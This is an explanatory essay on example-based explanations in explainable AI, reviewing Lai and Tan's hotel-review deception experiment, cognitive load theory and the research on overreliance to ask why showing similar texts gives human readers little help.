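# Why example-based explanations burden human reasoners: cognitive load and the difficulty of judging text similarity

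## What is an example-based explanation, and what must a reader do with it?

An example-based explanation explains a machine-learning model's decision by showing other cases, with their known answers, beside the case the model judged. A loan officer who asks why a model turned down an applicant might see the files of two earlier borrowers who both defaulted. The main alternative is a feature-based explanation, which marks the parts of the input, such as words in a text, that most influenced the decision. Both belong to explainable AI, a research field that tries to make models' outputs understandable to their users.

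The model is usually a classifier, which assigns each item to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns to do this from training data, a collection of items already labelled with the correct class. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them genuine posts from TripAdvisor and half invented by paid crowd workers. They trained a classifier on 80 percent of the reviews, and it distinguished genuine from deceptive reviews with 87 percent accuracy on the rest. Each of the remaining reviews could then serve as a new case for a person to judge after the model had classified it. To explain the model's prediction, Lai and Tan either highlighted the ten words with the heaviest weights in the classifier or placed two labelled training reviews underneath, which gave the reader two more texts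 to read.

### How designers choose the examples

A simple choice of example is the nearest neighbour, the training case closest to the new case by some numerical measure of distance. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to guess professions from online biographies and showed them the two nearest neighbours of each biography, whatever their labels. For each hotel review, Lai and Tan showed the nearest deceptive review and the nearest genuine one. The two neighbours of a biography can share a label, and then the labels alone are a hint. A person who always copied the nearest neighbour's profession would have been right 60 percent of the time. The hotel review examples always included one of each kind, so their labels gave no such hint and readers had to rely on comparing the texts.

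Prototypes are cases typical of a class or of the whole dataset, and designers pick them without regard to any particular new case. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes MMD-Critic, an algorithm that builds a list of prototypes by repeatedly adding the case that most reduces the mismatch between the prototypes and the whole dataset. This favors candidates that are close to many cases but not to prototypes already on the list, so the list covers the data without much repetition. According to *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021), some systems then display the prototype nearest to the new case.

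An influential example is chosen for its effect on training. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how the model's prediction would change if a given training case had been missing. Retraining the model without each case would take far too long, so they estimate the change with influence functions, a technique from statistics. The estimate combines three quantities: how steeply the model's error on the training case changes as its internal parameters shift, how steeply its error on the new case changes, and how strongly the rest of the training data constrain those parameters. The formula gives more influence to cases the model fits badly, so outliers can dominate.

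In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) applied the method to texts. A positive score means that deleting the training case should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score means that deleting it should raise it. To check this, they retrained a model that tells positive from negative sentiment. Removing the tenth of the training data with the highest scores cut average confidence by 6 percent, against 1.7 percent for a random tenth. The scores therefore reflect something real about the model, but a reader may not be able to see it in the examples. One of their models, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, correctly judged that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The training cases that most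 supported this judgment included the pair "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price".

With language models, the pool of candidates grows to thousands of documents, too many for anyone to read. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) point out in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* that existing systems often keep only the few highest-ranking documents, which tend to be outliers or to repeat one another. By their own measure of relevance, common selection methods often did worse than picking at random.

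### From words to distances

To find a nearest neighbour among texts, a program first turns each text into a list of numbers, called its representation. The simplest method counts words. Three invented reviews can illustrate this: A is "clean room, friendly staff", B is "room not clean, staff not friendly", and C is "spotless bathroom, helpful receptionist".

| Review | clean | room | friendly | staff | not | spotless | bathroom | helpful | receptionist |
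|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A common measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two lists' entries: d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …). Reviews A and B differ only in the column for "not", by two, so the distance between them is √(2²) = 2. Reviews A and C differ by one in each of eight columns, so the distance between them is √8, or about 2.8. The nearest neighbour of A is therefore B, which contradicts it, even though C makes nearly the same point as A in other words. Chen and colleagues used word counts and Euclidean distance to choose the neighbours of their biographies.

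Other systems take the representation from inside a neural network. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, run a text through a language model, take the numbers that its next-to-last layer produces for each word or piece of a word, and average them into one list. The distance between lists is measured as before. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, explain that systems use the model's representation because distances between raw inputs describe the data but reveal little about how the model works. The drawback is that the entries in the list no longer stand for anything a reader could name. In one new case from Su and colleagues' study, the task was to decide whether a sentence about two women embracing while holding to-go packages implies a second sentence, that two women are holding packages. The nearest neighbour was about two boys showing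 off their blue tongues. In both cases the second sentence restates part of the first, but a reader has to look for that similarity.

### One reader and three reviews

Lai and Tan print a full screen from their experiment, which shows what a crowd worker had to do. The new case is a complaint of about 120 words. In it, a couple spent two nights at the Omni in Chicago, where the room smelled of mildew, the eggs were runny, the coffee was not hot and room service did not reach them until mid-afternoon. The worker chooses between two buttons, "genuine" and "deceptive".

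The two examples appear below it. The deceptive one describes another couple's visit to the Ambassador East for an air show, with an overbooked hotel, worn furnishings and a slow restaurant. The genuine one is a cheerful account of a family's stay at the Hard Rock, with details such as the number of windows, the bathrobe in the closet and the bedside lamps. Together the examples run to more than 500 words, over four times the length of the text they are meant to explain.

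After reading all three reviews, the worker has to find the parallels between them, which are not marked on the screen. The Omni review and the deceptive example both open with the writer and a wife arriving for an event, and both writers complain about the room and the service. The Omni review and the genuine example both include small physical details. The worker has to hold one set of parallels in working memory while looking for the other, then form an overall impression of which example is closer. Most people would probably choose the deceptive one.

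The shared negative tone is weak evidence for the label, because real guests complain about hotels and paid writers can invent complaints. Lai and Tan mention more relevant cues from earlier research. Deceptive reviews tend to be less specific about how a place is laid out and to use less sensory and concrete language. A worker who knew this might weigh the mildew and the runny eggs against the lack of any description of the room's layout in the Omni review. The screen doesn't list these cues. It has only a note that the two reviews "may be useful in helping you decide", though the worker has seen three practice reviews with their answers before starting. The worker can then either apply the label "deceptive" to the new case or reject it, and a worker who rejects it is in roughly the same position as one who saw no examples.

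The last step assumes that cases with similar attributes are likely to have similar outcomes, a principle that Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) state for house prices in *Comparables XAI*. With several examples, the natural estimate is a weighted average, found by multiplying each example's price by its similarity to the new house, adding the results, and dividing by the sum of the similarities. Their interface showed the similarity scores and did this arithmetic for users, which is help that readers of hotel reviews don't get. Even with this help, some of the 25 students they asked to think aloud used only the closest one or two houses.

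A reader must account for the differences between an example and a new case as well as the similarities. In a second task, Chen and colleagues asked people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One participant found the example similar, noticed that the new person worked longer hours, and raised the estimate. That adjustment is sensible when a case is a short table of attributes, but in free text the reader must first work out what the attributes are.

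Some interfaces show more than cases and labels. Chen and colleagues also displayed the model's prediction for each example, so a reader could see whether it had got similar cases wrong. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) still uses this format, giving two nearest neighbours, each with its true label and the model's prediction, to a language model standing in for a study participant. None of this information explains why the cases count as similar. Microsoft's guidance for designers lists "criteria for similarity are not meaningful to users" among the common pitfalls. Readers also can't easily check that the example shown is the nearest one unless they have the whole collection, as *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) observes.

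An example can even contradict the prediction it accompanies. One of Su and colleagues' classifiers takes a vote among the five nearest training cases, but they print only the closest one to save space. For one harmful statement, about people "who cannot help themselves", the vote wrongly came out as benign, while the printed neighbour was labelled "harmful". A reader who saw both would have to decide whether to believe the prediction or the example.

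### What experiments measure

The obvious measure of whether this work helps is accuracy, the share of new cases that the person labels correctly. Reliance is how often the person's answer follows the model's prediction (Lai and Tan call this trust), and researchers can compute it only when the person sees that prediction. Overreliance is following the model when it is wrong.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 reviews right. Someone who always agrees with it also scores 80, because they accept all 20 of its errors. To do better, that person must overrule the model more times when it is wrong than when it is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) use the term complementary performance for cases where the person and the model together are more accurate than either alone. This standard is hard to meet. In a nutrition task from their list of earlier experiments,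 people scored 46 percent alone and 74 percent with the model's help, but the model alone scored 75 percent.

Researchers sometimes instead test how well people understand a model by asking them to predict its output. Bansal and colleagues warn that this proxy can mislead anyone who cares about decisions. People can predict a model's answer without knowing whether it is correct.

### The usual case for examples

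Advocates of example-based explanations argue that people already think in examples. Poché and colleagues hold that humans form concepts from examples and that explanations in the same form are therefore natural and intuitive. Su and colleagues assume that people naturally reason by analogy. *CoAX* (2026) simulates users of explanations as people who retrieve past cases from memory and compare them with the present one.

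If the argument holds for cases that a system picks and the reader has never seen, people should easily see how those cases relate to a new one, and they should judge new cases better with examples than without. Bansal and colleagues doubted that it holds for text. They left training examples out of their experiments because they thought readers would need extra mental effort to map each example onto the text at hand, which highlighting would avoid, but they did not test this.

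## What happened when people judged hotel reviews with similar reviews beside them?

In the hotel review experiment, which Lai and Tan presented in January 2019, workers who saw similar reviews did little better than workers who had no help. Lai and Tan suggested that this was because the examples added to the workers' cognitive load, the demand a task makes on working memory, and because people find it hard to judge how alike two texts are. The claim that examples burden readers of text comes from this experiment, and the same worry later led Bansal and colleagues to leave examples out of their study.

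### The reviews and the workers

The task comes from an earlier paper, *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011). To get reviews they knew were fake, Ott, Choi and colleagues paid people a dollar each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each writer was given the name and website of a Chicago hotel and told to imagine working in its marketing department for a boss who wanted a flattering review that sounded like a guest's. For the genuine half, the researchers took five-star reviews from TripAdvisor, dropped those by first-time authors, and picked 400 with a similar distribution of lengths to the fakes, so a reader can't spot a fake by its length. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) describes the full collection, which adds an equal number of negative reviews gathered the same way.

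Lai and Tan's classifier, a linear support vector machine, gives every word a fixed weight towards "genuine" or "deceptive" and adds up the weights of the words in a review. They chose a simple model because people generally find such models easier to interpret. Stronger models soon beat its 87 percent accuracy. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) got 90.9 percent on the same task with BERT, a neural language model. The human and machine scores below are therefore best read as the origin of an idea, since they don't show how well people do with current models.

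Each condition had 80 crowd workers, all in the United States, and nobody could take part twice. Each worker judged 20 of the 320 test reviews, so each review received five judgments per condition. Workers earned five cents per review plus two cents for each correct answer. Someone who worked hard enough to get 15 right would earn $1.30, only 10 cents more than they could expect from guessing throughout. Ott and colleagues had earlier tried to measure human accuracy on the same crowdsourcing marketplace but gave up because some workers seemed to be answering at random to get through more jobs.

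In four conditions, workers did not see the model's prediction. They saw the review alone, the review with its top ten words highlighted in one colour, the review with the same words in a heatmap that used darker shades for heavier weights, or the review with two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive. The highlighting did not show whether a word suggested a genuine or a deceptive review. In five more conditions, workers saw the prediction, either alone or with additional information.

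### How accurate the workers were

The last two columns of the table show how often workers followed the model when it was right and when it was wrong.

| What workers saw | Accuracy | Followed correct predictions | Followed wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review alone | 51.1% | – | – |
| Similar reviews | 54.4% | – | – |
| Highlighted words | 55.9% | – | – |
| Heatmap | 57.6% | – | – |
| Prediction alone | 61.9% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
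| Prediction and heatmap on random words | 69.3% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Prediction and similar reviews | 69.7% | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Prediction and a note that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% |

Without help, workers judged about 10.2 of 20 reviews correctly, which is close to chance. With similar reviews beside them, they judged about 10.9 correctly. The p-value for that gain was 0.056, meaning that if the examples had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. That is just above the 5 percent threshold researchers conventionally use for statistical significance. The gains from plain highlighting (p = 0.006) and the heatmap (p < 0.001) were statistically significant.

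When Lai and Tan compared the heatmap with the examples directly, the difference was not significant (p = 0.069), and plain highlighting was ahead of the examples by only 1.5 points. One result can pass the significance threshold and another miss it without the two differing reliably from each other, so these results don't establish that highlighting helps more than examples do.

In the lower half of the table, adding examples to the prediction raised accuracy from 61.9 to 69.7 percent, a significant gain and more than twice the one examples produced on their own. But workers did not become better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, as they should have if they had used the examples to check the prediction. They followed both correct and wrong predictions about 10 points more often than workers who saw the prediction alone. Accuracy rose because the model was usually right, so agreeing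 with it more often led to more correct answers.

Results from other conditions also suggest that similar reviews may have made the model's prediction more convincing without making it easier to check. A heatmap placed on random words gave no information about the review, yet accuracy with it reached 69.3 percent, almost the same as with the examples. When Lai and Tan falsely told workers that the model was only about 50 percent accurate, which would be a good reason to ignore it, accuracy still rose to 70.1 percent. No condition achieved complementary performance, since the best score, 74.6 percent, was well below the model's own.

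### Was the extra reading to blame?

Before running the experiment, Lai and Tan predicted that highlighting would help more than examples, because examples require reading two more reviews and so impose a greater cognitive load. They reported that the results did not support this prediction. They still used cognitive load to explain why examples alone had helped so little, and added that "estimating text similarity is a nontrivial task for humans". This explanation is plausible, as they said, but they proposed it after seeing the results and had collected no direct evidence for either part.

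The exit survey asked workers to guess their score and say whether the hints had influenced their decisions, but it didn't ask how hard the work was. Workers who said the examples had influenced them scored 56.2 percent, and those who said they had not scored 53.8 percent, a difference too small to support a conclusion. Nobody asked workers which of the two examples they thought was closer to the new case, so there is no way to know whether they judged similarity badly, judged it well without benefiting, or didn't try to judge it.

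The closest thing to a measure of cognitive load is the time people took. Workers who saw examples but no prediction took 14.4 minutes on average, the longest of any condition. The average across all conditions was about 11 minutes, and the fastest group, which saw the prediction and the note about its accuracy, took 8.3. The longer time is consistent with an extra burden, as Lai and Tan say, but three texts take longer to read than one even when comparing them is easy.

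The average time of 14.4 minutes is surprisingly short. The fake reviews that Ott and colleagues collected averaged 116 words. If the other reviews were about as long, 20 screens with three reviews each come to nearly 7,000 words. Reading them at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute would take 28 minutes, not counting time for thinking, the practice reviews or the survey. The average worker finished everything in about half that time, so many workers must have skimmed or skipped the examples.

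This makes the small gain harder to interpret. People sometimes skip a text to avoid effort, so cognitive load could still be the cause. But skipping was also reasonable at two cents per correct answer. Either way, the experiment is weaker evidence than it seems of how well people compare texts, because they may not have done much of the comparing.

These accuracy scores are also poorly suited to detecting cognitive load. People who judge the reviews unaided are already at chance, so a heavier load can hardly push accuracy lower. It could at most cancel part of any gain from the examples. Lai and Tan checked whether accuracy declined over the 20 reviews, as it might if workers grew tired, and found no downward trend. But they pooled all nine conditions, so a decline among workers with examples could have gone unnoticed.

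### Other explanations for the small gain

Perhaps the similar reviews contained little information about deception. The classifier adds up many small cues. In a related classifier that Ott and colleagues trained, "chicago", "my", "husband" and "vacation" were among the strongest signs of a fake, and "floor", "bathroom", "small" and "on" were among the strongest signs of a genuine review. Some of these make sense once explained. Lai and colleagues point out that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. Ott and colleagues print two glowing reviews of the James hotel, a fake that names Chicago three times and mentions a husband and an anniversary, and a genuine one that does neither. But plenty of real guests travel with husbands, and a genuine review of an anniversary trip could easily be a close match for the fake, which would lead even a reader who judged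 similarity perfectly to the wrong label.

Lai and Tan do not report how often the closer of the two examples had the right label, so how often this happened is unknown. That number would limit what a reader could gain by following the closer example, however carefully they compared the texts.

An experiment with pictures suggests that the choice of neighbours can matter a great deal. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) used the same arrangement as Lai and Tan, showing people the nearest example from each class and no prediction. They call this neutral decision support, and they assume that people will copy the label of the example that looks most like the new case. Participants had to tell butterflies from moths. Those who saw neighbours chosen by a classifier that was 97.5 percent accurate scored only 60.5 percent,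 while those who saw a random butterfly and a random moth scored 77.5 percent. A third group scored 95.3 percent with neighbours chosen by a model that Liu and colleagues had also trained on people's answers to 4,000 questions about which of two pictures looks more like a third.

Every group had the same number of pictures, so the amount of material can't explain a gap of almost 35 points. The pattern was similar but weaker with chest X-rays, where the scores were 63.8 percent with the classifier's neighbours, 65.9 with random ones and 79.1 with those closer to human judgment. An accurate classifier can evidently pick neighbours that are no better than random examples, or even worse. Most people can compare two butterflies at a glance, but not two hotel reviews, so texts may well add a burden of their own. The experiment shows only that badly matched neighbours are enough to produce a disappointing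 result without that burden.

Another possible explanation is that the task is hard. Ott and colleagues asked three student volunteers to judge 160 of the positive reviews, half of them fake. The students got 61.9, 56.9 and 53.1 percent right, and only the best was reliably above chance. Their agreement with one another was 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One student labelled fewer than 12 percent of the reviews deceptive. People who don't know what gives a fake away also don't know which similarities to look for, and they don't learn this from seeing two more reviews. That would be true even if the reviews were short and comparing them took no effort. Teaching people the cues directly also has limits, since workers given the later tutorials by Lai and colleagues reached only about 60 percent accuracy.

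The students averaged 57 percent with no help, and *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* gives a human score of 61 percent for negative reviews. Both are higher than the 54.4 percent that Lai and Tan's workers scored with examples. The comparison is rough because the judges saw different samples of reviews, but who the judges are and how much they care may affect scores as much as the examples do.

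Highlighting may also have helped for a reason unrelated to ease of reading. Lai and Tan suspect that its gains came from the three practice reviews. In one of these, a fake, the highlighting repeatedly marked "my", so a worker who noticed could count pronouns in later reviews. One worker wrote, "I tried to match the pattern from the example". Workers in the examples condition also had practice reviews, but without highlighting to suggest a rule. One practice review may therefore account for part of highlighting's advantage over examples.

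Finally, the experiment was too small to reliably detect a gain of the size it measured. Each condition produced 1,600 judgments. If they were independent, the standard error of each accuracy score, which is the typical size of its random error, was √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1600), or 1.25 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two conditions was √2 times that, about 1.8 points. The examples raised accuracy by 3.3 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +6.8. The data are therefore compatible with no benefit and with one as large as the 6.5 points measured for the heatmap. If the true gain was 3.3 points, an experiment of this size would produce a statistically significant result a little less than half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of one, Lai and Tan would have needed about 180 workers per condition instead of 80.

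### What a decisive experiment would record

The accuracy score alone can't separate these explanations, and a little algebra shows why. Let q be the share of reviews for which the example that the reader finds closer has the right label. Let f be the share for which the reader adopts that example's label. There are only two labels and one example of each, so a reader who doesn't adopt the closer example's label must give the other one. If readers are equally willing to adopt right and wrong labels, then

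accuracy = fq + (1 − f)(1 − q).

If readers always follow the closer example (f = 1), an accuracy of 54.4 percent means that the closer example points to the correct answer only 54.4 percent of the time (q = 0.544), barely better than a coin flip. If the closer example is instead correct 90 percent of the time (q = 0.9), the same accuracy means that readers follow it only 55.5 percent of the time (f = 0.555), so they hardly use the examples. Better examples would improve accuracy in the first case but barely change it in the second.

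An experimenter could find q and f by asking readers which example is closer before they choose a label. Liu and colleagues asked people this kind of question about pictures, and it takes a few seconds to answer. The experimenter could then compare the answers with the model's distances. If the model's nearest neighbour usually had the right label but readers picked the other example as closer, the problem would be their similarity judgments. The problem would be how the designers chose the examples if the model's nearest neighbour often had the wrong label.

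Cognitive load should be measured separately. Readers could rate their effort after each review, or keep a string of digits in mind while they work, since people tend to forget more digits as the main task gets harder. The software should also record how long readers spend on each text, to show whether they read the examples. Asking some participants to think aloud, as Chen and colleagues later did with biographies and incomes, would show what they compare.

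The experiment should include a group that sees a random genuine review and a random deceptive one, matched in length to the nearest neighbours. This group would have as much to read as the group shown the nearest neighbours, so any difference in accuracy would come from which reviews they saw. Another group should see the same nearest neighbours cut down to a few sentences, with the relevant cues left in. If the amount of reading holds people back, the shorter versions should raise their accuracy. If the neighbours carry little information about deception, shortening them will save time but leave accuracy unchanged.

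## Where does the mental effort come from?

Lai and Tan blamed cognitive load for the small gain from similar reviews, but they did not measure that load. Research on memory and learning gives independent reasons to expect that comparing texts is hard work, and it allows rough estimates of how hard.

### What a reader has to hold in mind

Working memory holds the information a person is using at the moment, and its capacity is small. The best-known figure is seven items, from a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, points out that Miller meant seven as a rough estimate, and gathers evidence for a smaller limit of three to five chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person treats as one unit, such as the letters of a familiar word. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024) explains that researchers still disagree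 about how to define and measure the limit.

People can also remember items but forget where each one belongs. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people lists of words to remember and then tested them on one word at random. They made more errors with longer lists, but mostly confused the right word with another from the same list and very rarely with a word that had not been on it. Someone who reads three hotel reviews may likewise remember the mildew and the worn furniture but forget which hotel had which, although memory for connected text could differ from memory for word lists.

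Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed from the 1980s on, applies these limits to learning. Its central measure is element interactivity, the number of interdependent pieces of information a person must process together. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, contrast chemical symbols with algebra. A student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about chlorine, so a long list of symbols takes time to learn but puts little load on working memory. By their count, a novice has to relate 28 elements to understand why a/b = c becomes a = cb. An expert retrieves the whole procedure from long-term memory as a single element, so the load depends on the reader's expertise as well as the material.

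Cognitive load theory separates intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of the subject, from extraneous load, which comes from its presentation. In the hotel review task, the clues in the new review produce the intrinsic load. Comparing the new review with two others counts as extraneous load because the explanation adds that work.

This added work has high element interactivity. The reader can't judge the relevance of a complaint about a worn carpet in one example until they know whether the new case and the other example have similar complaints. To weigh that single point, they need a detail from each of the three reviews and the labels of the two examples. These five items already reach Cowan's upper limit for working memory.

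However, the texts stay on the screen, whereas people in memory experiments usually can no longer see the material. Chen, Paas and Sweller mention that writing some elements down reduces the number a person must hold in mind. A visible review does the same, because a reader who forgets a detail can look back. The limit should therefore mainly cause readers to reread, take longer or give up on comparisons.

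### The arithmetic of reading and comparing

Suppose each review has 150 words and people read 240 words a minute. Reading one review then takes 37.5 seconds. The two examples add 75 seconds, twice the time needed to read the review they explain, for a total of 112.5 seconds.

The reading speed is realistic. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so they would need 90 to 154 seconds for three reviews of 150 words each. That length is an assumption, and is somewhat above the average for the fake reviews that Ott and colleagues collected.

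These times cover reading but not comparing. If each review contains five relevant points, the reader can pair any point in the new case with any point in an example, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 possible pairings. Two examples give 50. In general, if the new case and each of k examples contain n points, there are kn² pairings. Readers don't check them all, so this is an upper limit on the search. A reader who already knows what matters, such as whether the reviewer describes the layout of the room, can look only for that in each text.

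Five points may be too few. Chen, Paas and Sweller count at least 16 interacting elements in a passage of similar length about a rare genetic syndrome, and two such passages would allow 256 pairings. Their count is debatable because, by the theory's definition, some of those elements don't interact. A reader can learn that the syndrome affects speech without thinking about its effect on the face. Chen, Paas and Sweller acknowledge that most work on counting elements concerns well-structured tasks such as mathematics, and that the counts are estimates, useful mainly for comparing tasks that differ greatly.

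Judging even one text involves more than reading it. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, asked 30 people whether medical abstracts belonged to the topics a classifier had predicted, then interviewed them. The participants described reading the text for evidence, learning what unfamiliar terms and the topic meant, and weighing the evidence to decide. They saw no examples, and each one would have given them another abstract to read, possibly with new terms to learn.

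### Looking from one text to another

Layout can add to the load. *The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect* (2019) defines the effect as people learning less from separate sources that refer to each other, such as a text and a picture, than from the same sources combined. Chen, Paas and Sweller illustrate it with a geometry problem. When the solution steps are beside the diagram, a student has to find each angle the steps name, which by their count involves about eight elements. Putting the steps inside the diagram, next to the angles, may reduce that to two.

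Distance doesn't fully explain the split-attention effect. In *The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect*, moving related items further apart increased the load on working memory and slowed people down in two experiments with simple materials. In a third experiment, which used a realistic lesson on the nervous system, distance affected neither learning nor the effort people reported.

In the geometry problem, most of the eight elements come from searching for angles, and readers of hotel reviews do a similar search. They take a detail from the new case and look for a match in the examples below it, which could be in any sentence or missing altogether. Placing the reviews side by side would shorten the distance, but readers would still have to search. Unlike the geometry steps, which make little sense without the diagram, each review makes sense by itself, so readers split their attention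 between reviews only if they try to compare them.

### Why tweets, long passages and tables differ

The next table extends the arithmetic to shorter and longer texts, assuming one relevant point for every 30 words.

| Text | Words | Relevant points | Time to read one | Time to read three | Possible pairings with each example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 30 | 1 | 7.5 seconds | 22.5 seconds | 1 |
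| Hotel review | 150 | 5 | 37.5 seconds | 112.5 seconds | 25 |
| Long passage | 600 | 20 | 2.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 400 |

When two texts get longer, the time needed to read them grows in proportion to their length, but the number of possible pairings between their parts grows with the square of the length. Two passages four times as long as a pair of hotel reviews take four times as long to read and allow 16 times as many pairings. Examples that work well as explanations for tweets could therefore be useless for long passages. Su and colleagues measure the simplicity of an explanation by the number of training cases it displays, and warn that too many could overload people, but three long passages take much more effort to compare than three tweets.

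In a table, the labels show which values to compare, such as one person's income with another's. A table with 11 attributes therefore needs only 11 comparisons per example, while two texts with 11 points each allow up to 121 pairings. Software can also highlight the cells that differ, which leaves fewer to check. An experiment that finds no extra load from examples in tables is therefore weak evidence about examples in text.

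### What measurements of load capture

Ratings are the simplest way to measure load. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a common questionnaire, asks people to rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers can average the six ratings into a score from 0 to 100. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used the questionnaire to compare three explanation formats for software that searches for good settings. The 213 participants reported less mental demand with explanations than without, and their overall scores did not differ between formats (p = 0.89). None of the formats showed similar cases, so the result shows only that an explanation can lower load. Averaging can also hide a change in one rating by combining it with ratings that stay the same, as physical demand would when someone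 reads another review.

Ratings depend on what people notice and how hard they try. Someone who ignores the examples may truthfully call the task easy. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) warns that ratings can also diverge from performance. For example, Qu and colleagues found that highlighted sentences and confidence scores improved participants' experience but not the accuracy of their judgements.

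Time is the most common objective measure of how efficiently people work with explanations, according to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024). In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people inspecting pictures of products took 4.50 seconds per picture with explanations and 4.61 without, so the explanations improved their work without slowing them down. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants took 3.55 minutes per scenario with explanations and 3.68 without, and the paper concludes partly from this that the explanations add no cognitive load. But people can work harder in the same amount of time, and they can save time by skipping what they find difficult. Total time also doesn't show how much of it people spent reading and how much they spent comparing.

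A secondary task is a small extra job, such as remembering digits or pressing a key at every tone, that people do alongside the main task. They do it worse as the main task takes up more of their working memory, so it can reveal effort that they don't report. But it may interfere with the main task, especially if it involves words or digits that people repeat silently while reading. It also measures total load without showing which step caused it.

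In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) point out that studies of AI-assisted decisions rarely measure cognitive load. Their own experiment did. They divided 288 people among six conditions and had each person accept or reject eight loan applications after eight practice ones. One group saw only the application, another also saw the model's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and four groups saw an explanation as well. In the example-based condition, participants saw the three nearest training cases, with the model's prediction for each. After every application, participants rated its difficulty from 1 to 7.

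The examples had no measurable effect on these ratings, on accuracy or on how often people followed the model. Participants' comments were evenly divided, with 11 calling the examples easy to understand or a fast way to compare applications and 11 saying they lacked detail or were hard to trust fully. People did find the task easier when the model was more confident, so the rating could detect some differences.

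The same experiment included counterfactual explanations, which were three altered versions of the application that would have changed the model's decision. They looked almost the same on screen as the nearest neighbours. In an exploratory analysis, Cau and Spano found that counterfactuals lowered reported load when the model was right, while nearest neighbours did not. If that result holds up, load depends on the content of the cases as well as the amount of material.

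The null result is evidence against the claim that examples always add load. It is much weaker evidence about texts, because the applications were tables of 11 attributes and, to reduce load, Cau and Spano highlighted every value that differed from the new case. With about 48 people per condition and a single rating question, they could also have missed a small effect. People who compared the cases easily could have given the same ratings as people who hardly looked at them.

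### When skipping an explanation makes sense

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) describe a choice between following the model, which takes almost no effort, and engaging with the task, either by solving it alone or by checking the model's answer. People weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort and time each strategy takes against the benefit of being right. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, reading a written argument for an answer takes about as much effort as reading the passage to answer the question.

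Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes, in which people had to choose the correct exit from four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Among 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which measured 50 by 50 squares, but made no reliable difference in small and medium ones. The researchers had expected it to help in medium mazes too.

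The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information, but people had to trace them through the maze themselves. Overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path and no different than with no explanation. When the part of the path beyond a wall turned blue instead, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. In another experiment, 114 people relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. A final experiment estimated how much money explanations were worth to 76 people, who valued them more when the maze was hard or the explanation was easy to follow.

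Hotel reviews with examples are a bad case by this account. The written directions at least described the maze in front of the person, while an example describes a different hotel. Reading the examples also takes twice as long as reading the new case, so they can't save effort and are worth reading only if they improve the answer. Let b be the payment for a correct answer, Δp the increase in the chance of being correct, and c the cost of the extra time and effort, in money. Reading the examples pays when

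b × Δp > c.

At Lai and Tan's rate of two cents per correct answer, the 3.3-point accuracy gain from examples alone was worth about 0.07 cents per review (2 × 0.033). If reading two examples takes 75 seconds, the worker earns about three cents an hour for reading them. Even examples that raised accuracy from 51 to 100 percent would have earned the worker only about 47 cents an hour.

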